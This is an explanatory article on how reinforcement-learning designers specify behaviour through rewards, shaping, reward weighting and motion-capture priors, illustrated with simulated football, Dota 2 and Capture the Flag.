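# Specifying behaviour in complex reinforcement-learning tasks such as team sports

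## What has to be specified, and why team games make it hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Designers choose the scoring rule rather than programming the behaviour directly, and an optimisation algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. Specifying behaviour means choosing the scoring rule, along with any examples, restrictions and practice opponents, so that the search produces the behaviour the designers intended.

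Team sports are good for studying how to specify behaviour. One line is enough to define who won a football match, but there is no obvious end to describing how to play in enough detail to move a body. Robotics researchers have treated football as a grand challenge since 1996, and the RoboCup community, which organises football between robot teams, aims to beat a human side by 2050.

### A match as a learning problem

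*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-against-two football match built at the AI company DeepMind. Four humanoid figures play in a physics simulator, with no fouls, no throw-ins and a ball that bounces back off the touchline. Every 30 milliseconds, each player receives measurements of its own body, the ball and the goalposts, and a partial view of the other players. It then sets a target position for each of its 56 joints. A training match lasts 45 seconds, so each player makes 1,500 decisions and sets 84,000 joint targets. The only basis for judging those decisions is the final win, loss or draw, which carries at most about 1.6 bits of information.

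A player's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Here the policy is a neural network that gives probabilities over actions. The reward function gives the player a number at each step. In the match Liu and colleagues define, this reward is zero until the last step, when each winner receives +1 and each loser −1, or everyone receives 0 for a draw. A reward that is almost always zero is called sparse. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the match. Training is meant to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events involved.

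Most algorithms also discount rewards, so that later ones count for less. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard form of the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The choice of γ affects how much the final result influences early decisions. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a win at the final whistle is worth about 0.0000003 at kick-off, so it has almost no influence on the opening decisions. With γ = 0.999, it is worth about 0.22.

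With one player, this set-up is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. A match requires the multiplayer extension, called a stochastic game. All four players act at once, the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player has its own reward function. A policy's expected return now depends on the other three players' policies, so "the best policy" is undefined until those policies are specified.

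Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. But a game can have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one to play. Suppose a team does well when one player goes to the ball and the other covers the space behind. Either player can take either role, so there are two equally good equilibria. If each player chooses by coin toss, they end up in the same role half the time. More generally, Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a team with a shared reward is a single decision problem for a central planner, but players who choose separately still have to settle on the same one of several optimal plans. Treating the other players as part of the environment is a common shortcut, but it is exact only while they stay fixed and is wrong while they are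 learning too.

Garrido-Merchán also considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate learning target when the players' interests are neither shared nor directly opposed. This problem doesn't arise between teams rewarded only for the match result, since one team's win is the other's loss. It does arise once a designer adds, say, a bonus for running towards the ball, because both teams can earn that bonus at the same time.

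### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

When a trained team plays badly, at least three things may have gone wrong. The score may have been wrong, so that even a perfect learner would have ended up with unwanted behaviour (a failure of specification). The score may have been right, but the agent never found behaviour that earned any reward (a failure of exploration). Or the agent may have earned some reward but been unable to tell which of its many actions had produced it (the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961).

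Pignatelli and colleagues separate exploration from credit assignment with a simple task in which an agent must pick up a key that later opens a door to a reward. The agent first gets through the door by luck, while exploring. Once that success is in its memory, it still has to work out that picking up the key mattered and its other movements did not, which is the credit assignment problem. Several common algorithms do poorly at this when successes are few and isolated, and replaying the successes more often helps a good deal. This is decent evidence that the two problems are distinct, although Pignatelli and colleagues concede that experimenters often tell them apart only by eye.

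The credit problem in football has two dimensions, one of which is time. Many algorithms give most of the credit to the actions just before the reward, so a tap-in gets too much and the long pass that made the chance gets too little. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish delayed rewards, where actions regularly affect the outcome but the evidence arrives late, from sparse rewards, where most actions make no difference to the outcome. People often lump the two together. A match judged by its result has both problems.

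Credit also has to be divided among teammates. When two players share a reward of +1, that one number doesn't determine how much each contributed, so *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that act in turn, calls the division underdetermined. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that when teams of language models share a final reward, training updates every agent as if all had contributed equally, even when one did most of the work. It proposes crediting each agent with the difference between the team's reward and what the team would have earned without that agent. For a football team, this would mean replaying matches with a player missing. A simulator allows that, but the replays take extra computation, and a single replay would show little about the player's contribution because results depend partly on luck.

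### Faithful rewards and learnable ones

A reward function defines the task and guides the agent as it learns to do it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), drawing on earlier work, describe these two roles in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Roy (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that they often conflict.

The win-loss reward specifies the goal well if the designer only wants to win, because a policy that maximises it wins as often as possible against the opponents it meets. If the designer also wants fair play, the reward is incomplete, since shoving an opponent over isn't penalised in a simulation without fouls. The reward is also a poor guide for learning. Liu and colleagues describe it as sparse and high in variance, with no direct information about how to play well.

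In *R2D-RL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) help show how much this matters. They trained attackers in short drills in a two-dimensional football simulator, always with a team reward of +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. Some runs added a shaped reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress, in this case for carrying the ball into areas from which goals are more likely. Some runs added an action mask, which blocks actions that make no sense at that moment. For the learning algorithm that performed best overall, the share of attacks that ended in a goal was:

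| Drill | Goal reward only | With shaping | With mask | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, empty goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| One attacker, one defender | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Several attackers, supporting teammate | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Several attackers, passing lanes | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The goal reward is the same in every row. Within this training budget, it is enough for a lone attacker but useless once teammates have to work together. The mask column matters because a mask blocks a few actions without changing the reward function. If the goal reward had been a poor statement of the task, a mask would not have fixed the problem. The agents lacked a way to find goals and learn from them.

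Each figure averages only three training runs, which lasted five million steps in the team drills, and the goal reward might have worked on its own with longer training. The mask also builds in some hand-written strategy, because it blocks every other action whenever a shot is possible. A second algorithm did worse in the supporting-teammate drill, scoring on 28 per cent of attacks with both aids and almost never with one or neither.

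Dense rewards, which arrive at nearly every step, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also rewarded their players for moving quickly towards the ball and for sending it quickly towards the goal. An agent can learn from such rewards within seconds of play. By the designers' own account, these rewards are also deliberately short-sighted and do not directly encourage coordination. If players were rewarded only for approaching the ball, both teammates would chase it all match. Roy traces the general problem to designers checking that a reward favours the right behaviour in the situations they imagine, when the agent goes on to encounter others. Correcting the reward function is also awkward, because its parts compete with one another over time in ways that are hard to foresee. One restricted form of dense reward, potential-based shaping, adds frequent rewards without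 changing which policies are best. With other forms, a designer risks specification gaming, where the agent scores well through behaviour nobody wanted.

### Why not a script, or a recording?

Specifying the behaviour directly instead of through rewards is also hard, because a script would have to cover every situation, including what the three other players are doing. Even with the ball in the same spot, a pass that is right when the teammate is about to run into space is wrong when the teammate is about to stand still. Liu and colleagues note that a pass depends as much on the players' shared understanding of the situation as on precise movement. They also point out that the best behaviour may change with the opponents, particularly in games where strategies beat one another in a cycle, so none is best overall.

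Scripts can still work. In the RoboCup 2D simulation league, where a player's commands are little more than turn, dash, kick, catch and tackle, the hand-coded team HELIOS has won the title several times. For a player with 56 joints, a script would also have to specify how to stay upright while kicking.

A demonstration is a recording of the desired behaviour, and human footballers produce plenty of it. Liu and colleagues used about an hour and three quarters of motion capture from staged scenes of play. The recordings tracked points on human bodies, which the researchers first had to fit to a simulated body 1.5 metres tall. That gave them a sequence of poses, but not the joint commands needed to move a body with its own masses and strength limits through them. To get the commands, they cut the recordings into clips of four to eight seconds and used reinforcement learning to train a separate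 policy to follow each clip. The tracked data also left out the ball. A person could not simply take control of the simulated player and demonstrate the behaviour either, because humans have no natural way to steer that many joints.

If all of this were solved and someone had complete recordings of matches, including every command, the simplest approach would be to train a policy to predict the recorded action in each situation. Roy gives two limits to this kind of copying. It works only for behaviour that somebody has already observed, and it suffers from compounding error. A small slip puts the player in a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, so its next action is a little worse, and it drifts further from the recorded situations. In a match, the opponents add to the drift because they have no reason to repeat what the recorded opponents did. Demonstrations can still teach a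 body to run and turn, but they don't fully specify how to play.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Good rewards can be hard to write or to learn from, and in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (or on the step from one state to the next) and not on the earlier history. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks exist whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce.

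One of their examples is a figure on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Similarly, a designer might want a footballer to send two penalties to the same side, either left or right. Suppose the state records only whether this is the first penalty or the second. Any Markov reward then consists of four numbers: *a* for left and *b* for right on the first penalty, and *c* for left and *d* for right on the second. The acceptable policies earn *a + c* (left, left) and *b + d* (right, right), while the unacceptable ones earn *a + d* and *b + c*. Each pair of policies adds up to *a + b + c + d*, so the two acceptable policies cannot each earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever the numbers and even if the second penalty is discounted.

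Some requirements about how a team plays cannot be captured by any Markov reward, however carefully it is written. This is especially true of requirements that tie one decision to another, such as keeping to a plan once chosen. Winning a match does not have this problem, because "+1 for being ahead at the end" is a valid Markov reward as long as the state includes the score and the clock.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward. The share of inexpressible sets tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. These are toy problems, and the theorem itself rests on counter-examples, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) observes, and does not identify exactly which tasks a Markov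 reward cannot express. Bowling and colleagues later gave an exact condition. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises it, a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference obeys the four classical axioms of rational choice under uncertainty and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

The designer of the penalty taker could get round this limit by rewarding only "always left", which is easy to do but excludes half of the acceptable behaviour. Or the designer could include the side of the first penalty in the state, so that the reward for the second can depend on it. Reward machines do this systematically. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that they add just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. Remembering the whole history is impractical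 because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finite environments. It constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when none does. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs that set as input, and nobody can write down such a set for a football team.

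## Rewarding intermediate steps

Since nobody can list the acceptable ways to play football, designers usually keep the match result as the goal and add rewards for things that tend to lead to it, such as winning the ball or moving it upfield. The reward at each step becomes a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ might be the match result and r₂ the distance the ball has just moved forward. The weights set how much each term counts relative to the others. If a win is worth 1 and each metre of forward ball movement is worth 0.01, then 100 metres is worth as much as a win. A team can accumulate that distance without threatening the goal, by repeatedly passing the ball back and moving it forward again.

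*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) defines the reward as a sum of this kind for a simulated factory in which up to eight agents carry items between machines. In one version, an agent earned 1.0 for each finished task and lost 0.1 per time step, 0.2 for operating a machine, 0.1 for leaving the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1.0 for ignoring an emergency signal. An agent can finish sooner by ignoring the signal, so the penalty has to outweigh the time saved.

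Each reward term can also have its own discount factor. With a decision every 30 milliseconds, a factor of 0.99 puts most of the weight on roughly the next three seconds, and 0.999 on the next thirty. A designer can therefore use a horizon of a few seconds for running towards the ball and one as long as the match for winning. The learner computes a separate discounted sum for each term, then combines the sums.

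### When a sensible bonus changes the best policy

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a particular place. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first attempts. Progress towards the goal earned a reward, but heading the other way carried no penalty, and the agent ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent had learned correctly from this reward, since each lap earned reward for the part that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing for the rest.

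In an imaginary football drill, the ball is either in midfield or near the opponents' goal. From midfield, the team can only move it forward, and near the goal, it can move the ball back or shoot. A shot always scores, earns a reward of 10 and ends the drill. The ball starts in midfield and the discount factor is 0.9. Without shaping, moving forward and shooting returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, while passing back and forth forever returns 0.

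Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 each time the ball moves forward. Moving forward and shooting then returns 3 + 9 = 12. Passing back and forth earns the bonus on every other decision, for a return of 3 + 3 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.9⁴ + …, or about 15.8, so the best policy is now never to shoot.

A bonus for touching the ball has the same flaw. A player can stand over the ball and tap it at every step.

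### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the added reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough measure of how promising that state is. The shaping reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is the discounted change in potential:

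F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving the ball forward now earns something, and moving it back costs something. To see what this does to the return, add up the shaping rewards over a run of T steps, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed before the agent acts. From a given starting state, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best ones, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. This is useful because training a large neural network seldom ends at an exact optimum.

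In the drill, let the potential be 3 in midfield, 6 near the goal and 0 once the drill is over. Moving forward earns 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, moving back earns 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, and shooting earns 10 − 6 = 4. The returns from midfield are:

| Policy | Goal only | Forward bonus of 3 | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward and shoot | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| Pass back and forth forever | 0 | 15.8 | −3 |

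Each potential-based return is lower than the corresponding goal-only return by exactly 3, the potential of midfield. Without discounting, a pass forward would give a reward of 3 and a pass back a reward of −3, so the loop would give no net reward.

The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero once the match is over. Otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the sum, and a team earns extra reward for having the ball near the opponents' goal at the final whistle. With no discounting, Klassen's version also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually.

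The discount factor in F must also match the one the learner applies to that reward. Suppose the drill's designer used plain differences as rewards, +3 forward and −3 back, while the learner discounted by 0.9. Each loop would yield 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and the advantage of shooting over looping would shrink from 9 to about 5. Ritz and colleagues broke this rule in most of their experiments, using 1.0 in the shaping and 0.95 in the learner. They judged the practical effect negligible after running one scenario with matching values, which is weak evidence for ignoring the rule elsewhere. They also note that nobody has proved that the deep-learning algorithms they used reach an optimum.

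Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary in a limited sense. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change can make a worse policy best in some environment, though not necessarily in the one at hand. In the drill, a forward bonus of 1 would be harmless, because shooting would return 10 and looping only about 5.3. Looping becomes the better policy at a bonus of about 2.1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Applying such a result requires knowing how the task works, though, and nobody can calculate the safe bonus for a full football match.

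Any potential is safe, but some are much more useful than others. Klassen notes that the ideal one is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the drill, this is 9 in midfield and 10 near the goal. Moving forward and shooting then both earn 0, while passing back earns −1.9, so the agent gets immediate feedback on a mistake. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate, such as the distance to a target or the number of subgoals still to reach.

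In Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial estimates. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention this result, by Wiewiora, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. It helps explain why a bad estimate does no lasting harm, since the potential works like a first guess that experience can correct.

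It is less clear how much potential-based shaping helps a complicated body learn. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. Its main benefit was that the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how they were scaled, so a badly chosen weight did less damage.

### More than one player

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the guarantee to several players, and Lu and colleagues proved it and its converse. When the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary decision problem in which shaping lowers the return of all its policies by the same amount, so its best responses stay the same. Nash equilibria consist of best responses, so the set of equilibria doesn't change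 either. Each player can have a different potential.

Potential-based shaping leaves a game's equilibria in place, but this doesn't determine which one the players will learn. Suppose two attackers can each commit to a risky passing move or play safe. Each earns 4 if both commit, a player who commits alone earns 0, and a player who plays safe earns 3 whatever the teammate does. Both committing is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. But a player who thinks the teammate is equally likely to do either expects 2 from committing and 3 from playing safe. Garrido-Merchán notes that players who learn independently, with some randomness in their choices, tend towards the less risky equilibrium over the one with the higher reward.

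Potential-based reward shaping affects what players try while they are learning, so it can influence which behaviour they settle on. In *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011) used a small part of football in which, for example, three players try to keep the ball from two opponents in a small area. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* describes potentials for this game that encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles. In their summary of multi-agent research, Ritz and colleagues say that such shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the heuristic. In humanoid football, Liu and colleagues had no success with added rewards for coordination.

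The guarantee also covers only added rewards that are differences in potential. Rewarding a player whenever a teammate does well generally doesn't take that form. It changes what the player is trying to achieve, which designers sometimes intend.

### Dividing reward within a team

In 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game. The game was Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they divided reward among the five with a number τ between 0 and 1, which they called team spirit. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero actually receives

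rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the average.

In a two-player football team, the weight τ that a player's reward gives to the team average, rather than to the player's own score, can change whether an attacker shoots or passes. Suppose a player earns 1 for scoring, and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance with a shot, while an unmarked teammate would have a 60 per cent chance after a pass. Shooting is worth 0.3(1 − τ) + 0.15τ to the attacker, and passing is worth 0.3τ. Passing is worth more only if τ is above two thirds. At lower values, even a perfect learner would shoot, although a pass is twice as likely to lead to a goal.

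The obvious setting is therefore τ = 1, and Berner and colleagues agree that this is what they ultimately care about. They started lower because credit assignment is hard when most of the signal an agent gets about fighting comes from its teammates' fights. In their tests, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start of training, but values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected τ = 1 to be best later on, but the tests covered only early training.

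The rest of the reward came from the team members' own knowledge of Dota 2. Some of its terms were:

| Event | Reward | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 | Every hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who did it |
| One second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

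The designers subtracted 0.6 from the reward for killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own rewards, and the total was too high. Because the terms in a weighted sum overlap, each weight is hard to interpret on its own.

Destroying a barracks starts with a larger reward than winning the game, but that reward shrinks over time. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise outweigh early ones. After 40 minutes a barracks is worth about 0.8, against 5 for winning. The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, which kept the game zero-sum, so the two teams could not both profit from the same bonus.

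Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping and say that the guarantees do not apply. The term for a hero's health is similar to potential-based shaping, since it rewards gains and penalises losses. The term for gold differs because a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after losing it. An accidental discovery suggests that the shaped reward did not perfectly track winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55 per cent of games against the original. The researchers believe training had missed this improvement because both versions earned about the same shaped reward.

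In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the shaping and rewarded only the final result. They also lengthened the horizon, the period over which future rewards count substantially, from 180 seconds to an hour. To their surprise, the system learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. It reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play is 0, the hand-written opponent about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254. It learned much more slowly than with shaping, and its play was weaker early in the game than in the later fights. Without the faster learning that shaping gave in this game, the project might not have been affordable. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding only the result would eventually have produced a system that could beat the champions.

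### Letting match results choose the weights

A designer can search for weights that produce winning teams instead of guessing them. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this for Capture the Flag, played in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two each try to steal the other's flag and carry it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player sees only the picture on its own screen and takes 4,500 actions per game.

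The game already awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own table of 13 weights, one for each kind of scoring event. Training ran in two loops. In the inner loop, an agent used ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its expected discounted reward under its current weights. The outer loop adjusted the weights, and settings such as the learning rate, to maximise the probability of winning.

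The outer loop used population-based training. Thirty agents learned at once, playing with and against one another. Periodically, the system took two agents and used their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from past results, to estimate the chance that a team of the first would beat a team of the second. If the estimate was below 70 per cent, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's policy, reward weights and settings. Each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. After a change, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again, to give the inner loop time to respond.

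The reward weights changed considerably over 450,000 games. Early on, agents put a large reward on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents defended their home base more often towards the end of training, which is consistent with the larger penalty. A designer using fixed weights would have had to choose between a reward suited to beginners and one suited to experts.

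The trained agents won more often than strong human players, and a pair of them captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Agents that trained by self-play on the game's standard points improved but levelled off below the strong humans. This last comparison overstates the benefit of the learned reward weights, because those agents also lacked the population of varied opponents and the more elaborate network. The results are good evidence that the full method works, but weaker evidence of how much of the gain came from tuning the rewards.

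Win-only training failed in Capture the Flag but partly succeeded in Dota 2, and the difference is hard to explain. The Capture the Flag agents learned from pixels, while OpenAI Five received lists of positions, health and other facts about the game, and the two projects differed in many other ways. Whether a sparse reward is enough seems to depend on the whole set-up, not just the length of the game.

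Tuning weights this way still requires someone to choose the list of events, and no weighting can reward good positioning if positioning isn't on the list. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the outer loop as greedy, because it favours whatever wins now, and say that keeping the population diverse is difficult. Because the outer loop selects only on winning, it will favour unfair or unattractive play whenever that helps agents win.

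### How designers choose rewards in practice

Most projects have no outer loop of this kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and corresponded with the researchers behind many of them. They found that trial-and-error design was pervasive. The designer trains an agent, watches it, adjusts the reward and trains again. One danger is that the reward ends up suiting a particular learning algorithm and no longer measures what the designer wanted.

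Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaped rewards to encourage behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a driver from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues think less visible failures may be worse. Shaping can speed up learning, and so appear to help, while lowering the best performance the agent could reach.

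"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks that a designer can make on a reward function. One is to compare two sequences of events and see whether the reward ranks them as people would. A reward for each completed pass fails this check if endless passing earns more than scoring a goal, since people prefer the goal. The designer can discover this without training an agent. The paper also advises designers to define the true reward separately from any shaping (extra rewards meant to guide learning), to report both, and to adjust only the shaping by trial and error. Defining the true reward is easier in football than in driving, because people rarely dispute who won.

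OpenAI Five's designers wrote most of the reward at the start and made only minor changes afterwards. But they later noticed that all five heroes tended to move as a group, which helped in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. So they assigned heroes to parts of the map at random and penalised them for leaving. A later test indicated that this may not have been needed.

Researchers have also tried to automate reward design, for instance by having language models write reward functions. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) learns a shaped reward for several agents from the sparse reward alone. The method ranks the agents' runs by the sparse reward they earned, then trains a neural network to give a reward at each step so that the runs' totals reproduce this ranking. The agents train on the network's rewards and produce new runs, and the cycle repeats.

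Abboud and Gal prove that if the new reward ranks all runs exactly as the old one does, each player's best responses to fixed opponents and the Nash equilibria stay the same. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects. When they do, as is often the case in football, two rewards that rank runs identically can favour different actions. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 under the old reward and 0, 3 and 10 under the new one. The middle outcome for certain has a higher expected reward than an even chance of the best or worst under the old reward, but a lower one under the new reward. The condition also requires ties to remain ties, so two failed attacks that both earned 0 must receive equal totals under the new reward, and a trained network will do this only approximately.

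Their experiments used agents navigating a grid while seeing only what was near them. The method learned from less experience as rewards became sparser and agents more numerous, and it carried over to grids it had not been trained on. When the agents explored too little, they could start moving in loops, which the learned reward then reinforced. More exploration reduced the problem.

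## Using recorded human behaviour as a prior

Every reward in the last section used something a designer could define, such as a goal scored or a metre gained. Running is harder to define, because a reward for speed doesn't specify how the arms should swing or where the weight should go in a turn. People who run well can rarely explain these things, but motion capture can record how they move. It tracks the positions of points all over the body many times a second, so the recordings include details that nobody has noticed or named.

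Without recordings, an agent settles on whatever movement earns the reward. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes an early simulated humanoid that learned to cross obstacle courses by trial and error. It started by twitching and falling over, needed a large amount of data before it made progress, and ended up with movements too strange to be practical on a robot. Designers often respond with complex rewards for plausible movement, as Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They then have to choose reward terms and weights again.

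A policy can be trained solely to copy recorded behaviour, or the recording can supply a behaviour prior, which is a policy or movement model that the agent learns beforehand and that biases its later learning. With a prior, the reward still determines what counts as good play, but some behaviours become easier to find or less heavily penalised. For example, a recording of a footballer turning left is more useful for learning how to turn than for deciding when to do so.

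### From clips to a movement controller

One way to use a prior is to change the actions available to the agent. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018) built a movement controller from a public motion-capture library, cut into snippets of roughly two to six seconds. Just over half showed walking, running, jumping and turning, and most of the rest showed people standing and moving their hands. Liu and colleagues later trained the same design on football movements for their simulated players.

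The first step is to train a separate policy to follow each snippet and so supply the missing joint commands. Merel and colleagues trained 2,707 of these tracking policies, and Liu and colleagues trained 1,245. Each policy can perform a single movement lasting a few seconds.

The second step is distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of others. The researchers ran each tracking policy many times and added random noise to its commands, so that the body strayed from the recorded path. At each moment they stored the policy's command before adding the noise. The data therefore include corrections for small deviations, which addresses the compounding error that affects plain copying.

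A single controller for thousands of movements also needs to know which one to perform. During training, an encoder network receives the next few states of the body and compresses them into a short vector *z*, called a motor intention. A decoder network receives *z* and the current state of the body *x*, and outputs the joint commands *a*. The two networks train together to maximise the expected value of this sum over the time steps *t*:

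log π(aₜ | xₜ, zₜ) + β [log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, future states)]

The first term is high when the decoder π assigns a high probability to the stored command. With this term alone, the encoder could pass on every detail of the coming movement, and the decoder might learn little about moving in general.

The second term uses *p*, a fixed rule for how intentions normally change. In Merel and colleagues' version, each new intention is 0.95 times the last one plus random noise, so the correlation between intentions falls by half after about 14 steps. The term is high when the new intention is likely given the last one, which encourages intentions to change gradually.

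The third term uses *q*, the encoder's probability distribution over intentions, and is high when *q* is spread over many intentions instead of concentrated on one.

Averaged over the encoder's choices, the expression in square brackets equals minus the KL divergence of *q* from *p*. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero when they are equal. Here it penalises the information that the encoder passes to the decoder, and β sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call this a latent bottleneck, because the information has to pass through *z*, a variable that does not appear in the recordings. The penalty favours sending only what the decoder can't infer from the state of the body, so the decoder handles much of the balancing.

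Merel and colleagues tested this by turning a clip into a fixed sequence of intentions and feeding it to the decoder. The decoder kept the body stable, whereas fixed sequences of joint commands almost always failed after even a small disturbance. The controller tracked best with a medium penalty weight, β = 0.1. It tracked worse when each intention had 20 numbers instead of 60, and when the rule *p* no longer linked each intention to the one before.

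In the last step, the designers discard the encoder and freeze the decoder. A new high-level policy then learns the task by choosing motor intentions, which the decoder turns into joint commands. DeepMind notes that random intentions produce coherent movement, whereas random joint commands make the body twitch and fall. A policy that starts by acting at random is therefore much more likely to reach a reward when it chooses intentions. This advantage doesn't come from shortening the action, since in humanoid football an intention has 60 numbers and the body has 56 joints.

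Merel and colleagues trained high-level policies to run to a series of targets using only a sparse reward, and the movement looked fairly human. The policies learned more slowly and finished with lower scores when their controller had been trained with almost no penalty on information (β = 0.001) than when it had a tighter bottleneck.

### Staying close to several skills

The movement controller makes it easy to run and turn but doesn't help a player decide what to do with the ball. Liu and colleagues therefore trained policies on four solo drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. They distilled each policy into a drill prior, which imitates the policy without observing the drill's target. The dribbling prior, for example, dribbles in no particular direction, so it can be useful anywhere on the pitch.

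These priors don't control the player in a match. They impose a penalty on its policy for departing from them. At each step the policy *p* gives probabilities over motor intentions, and so does a prior μ. The penalty is the KL divergence:

D(p ‖ μ) = the average, over intentions drawn from p, of log [p(z) / μ(z)]

The penalty is large when the player often chooses intentions that are very unlikely under the prior, but small when the player only uses part of the prior's repertoire. For example, if the prior splits its probability evenly between two moves and the player always chooses the same one, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

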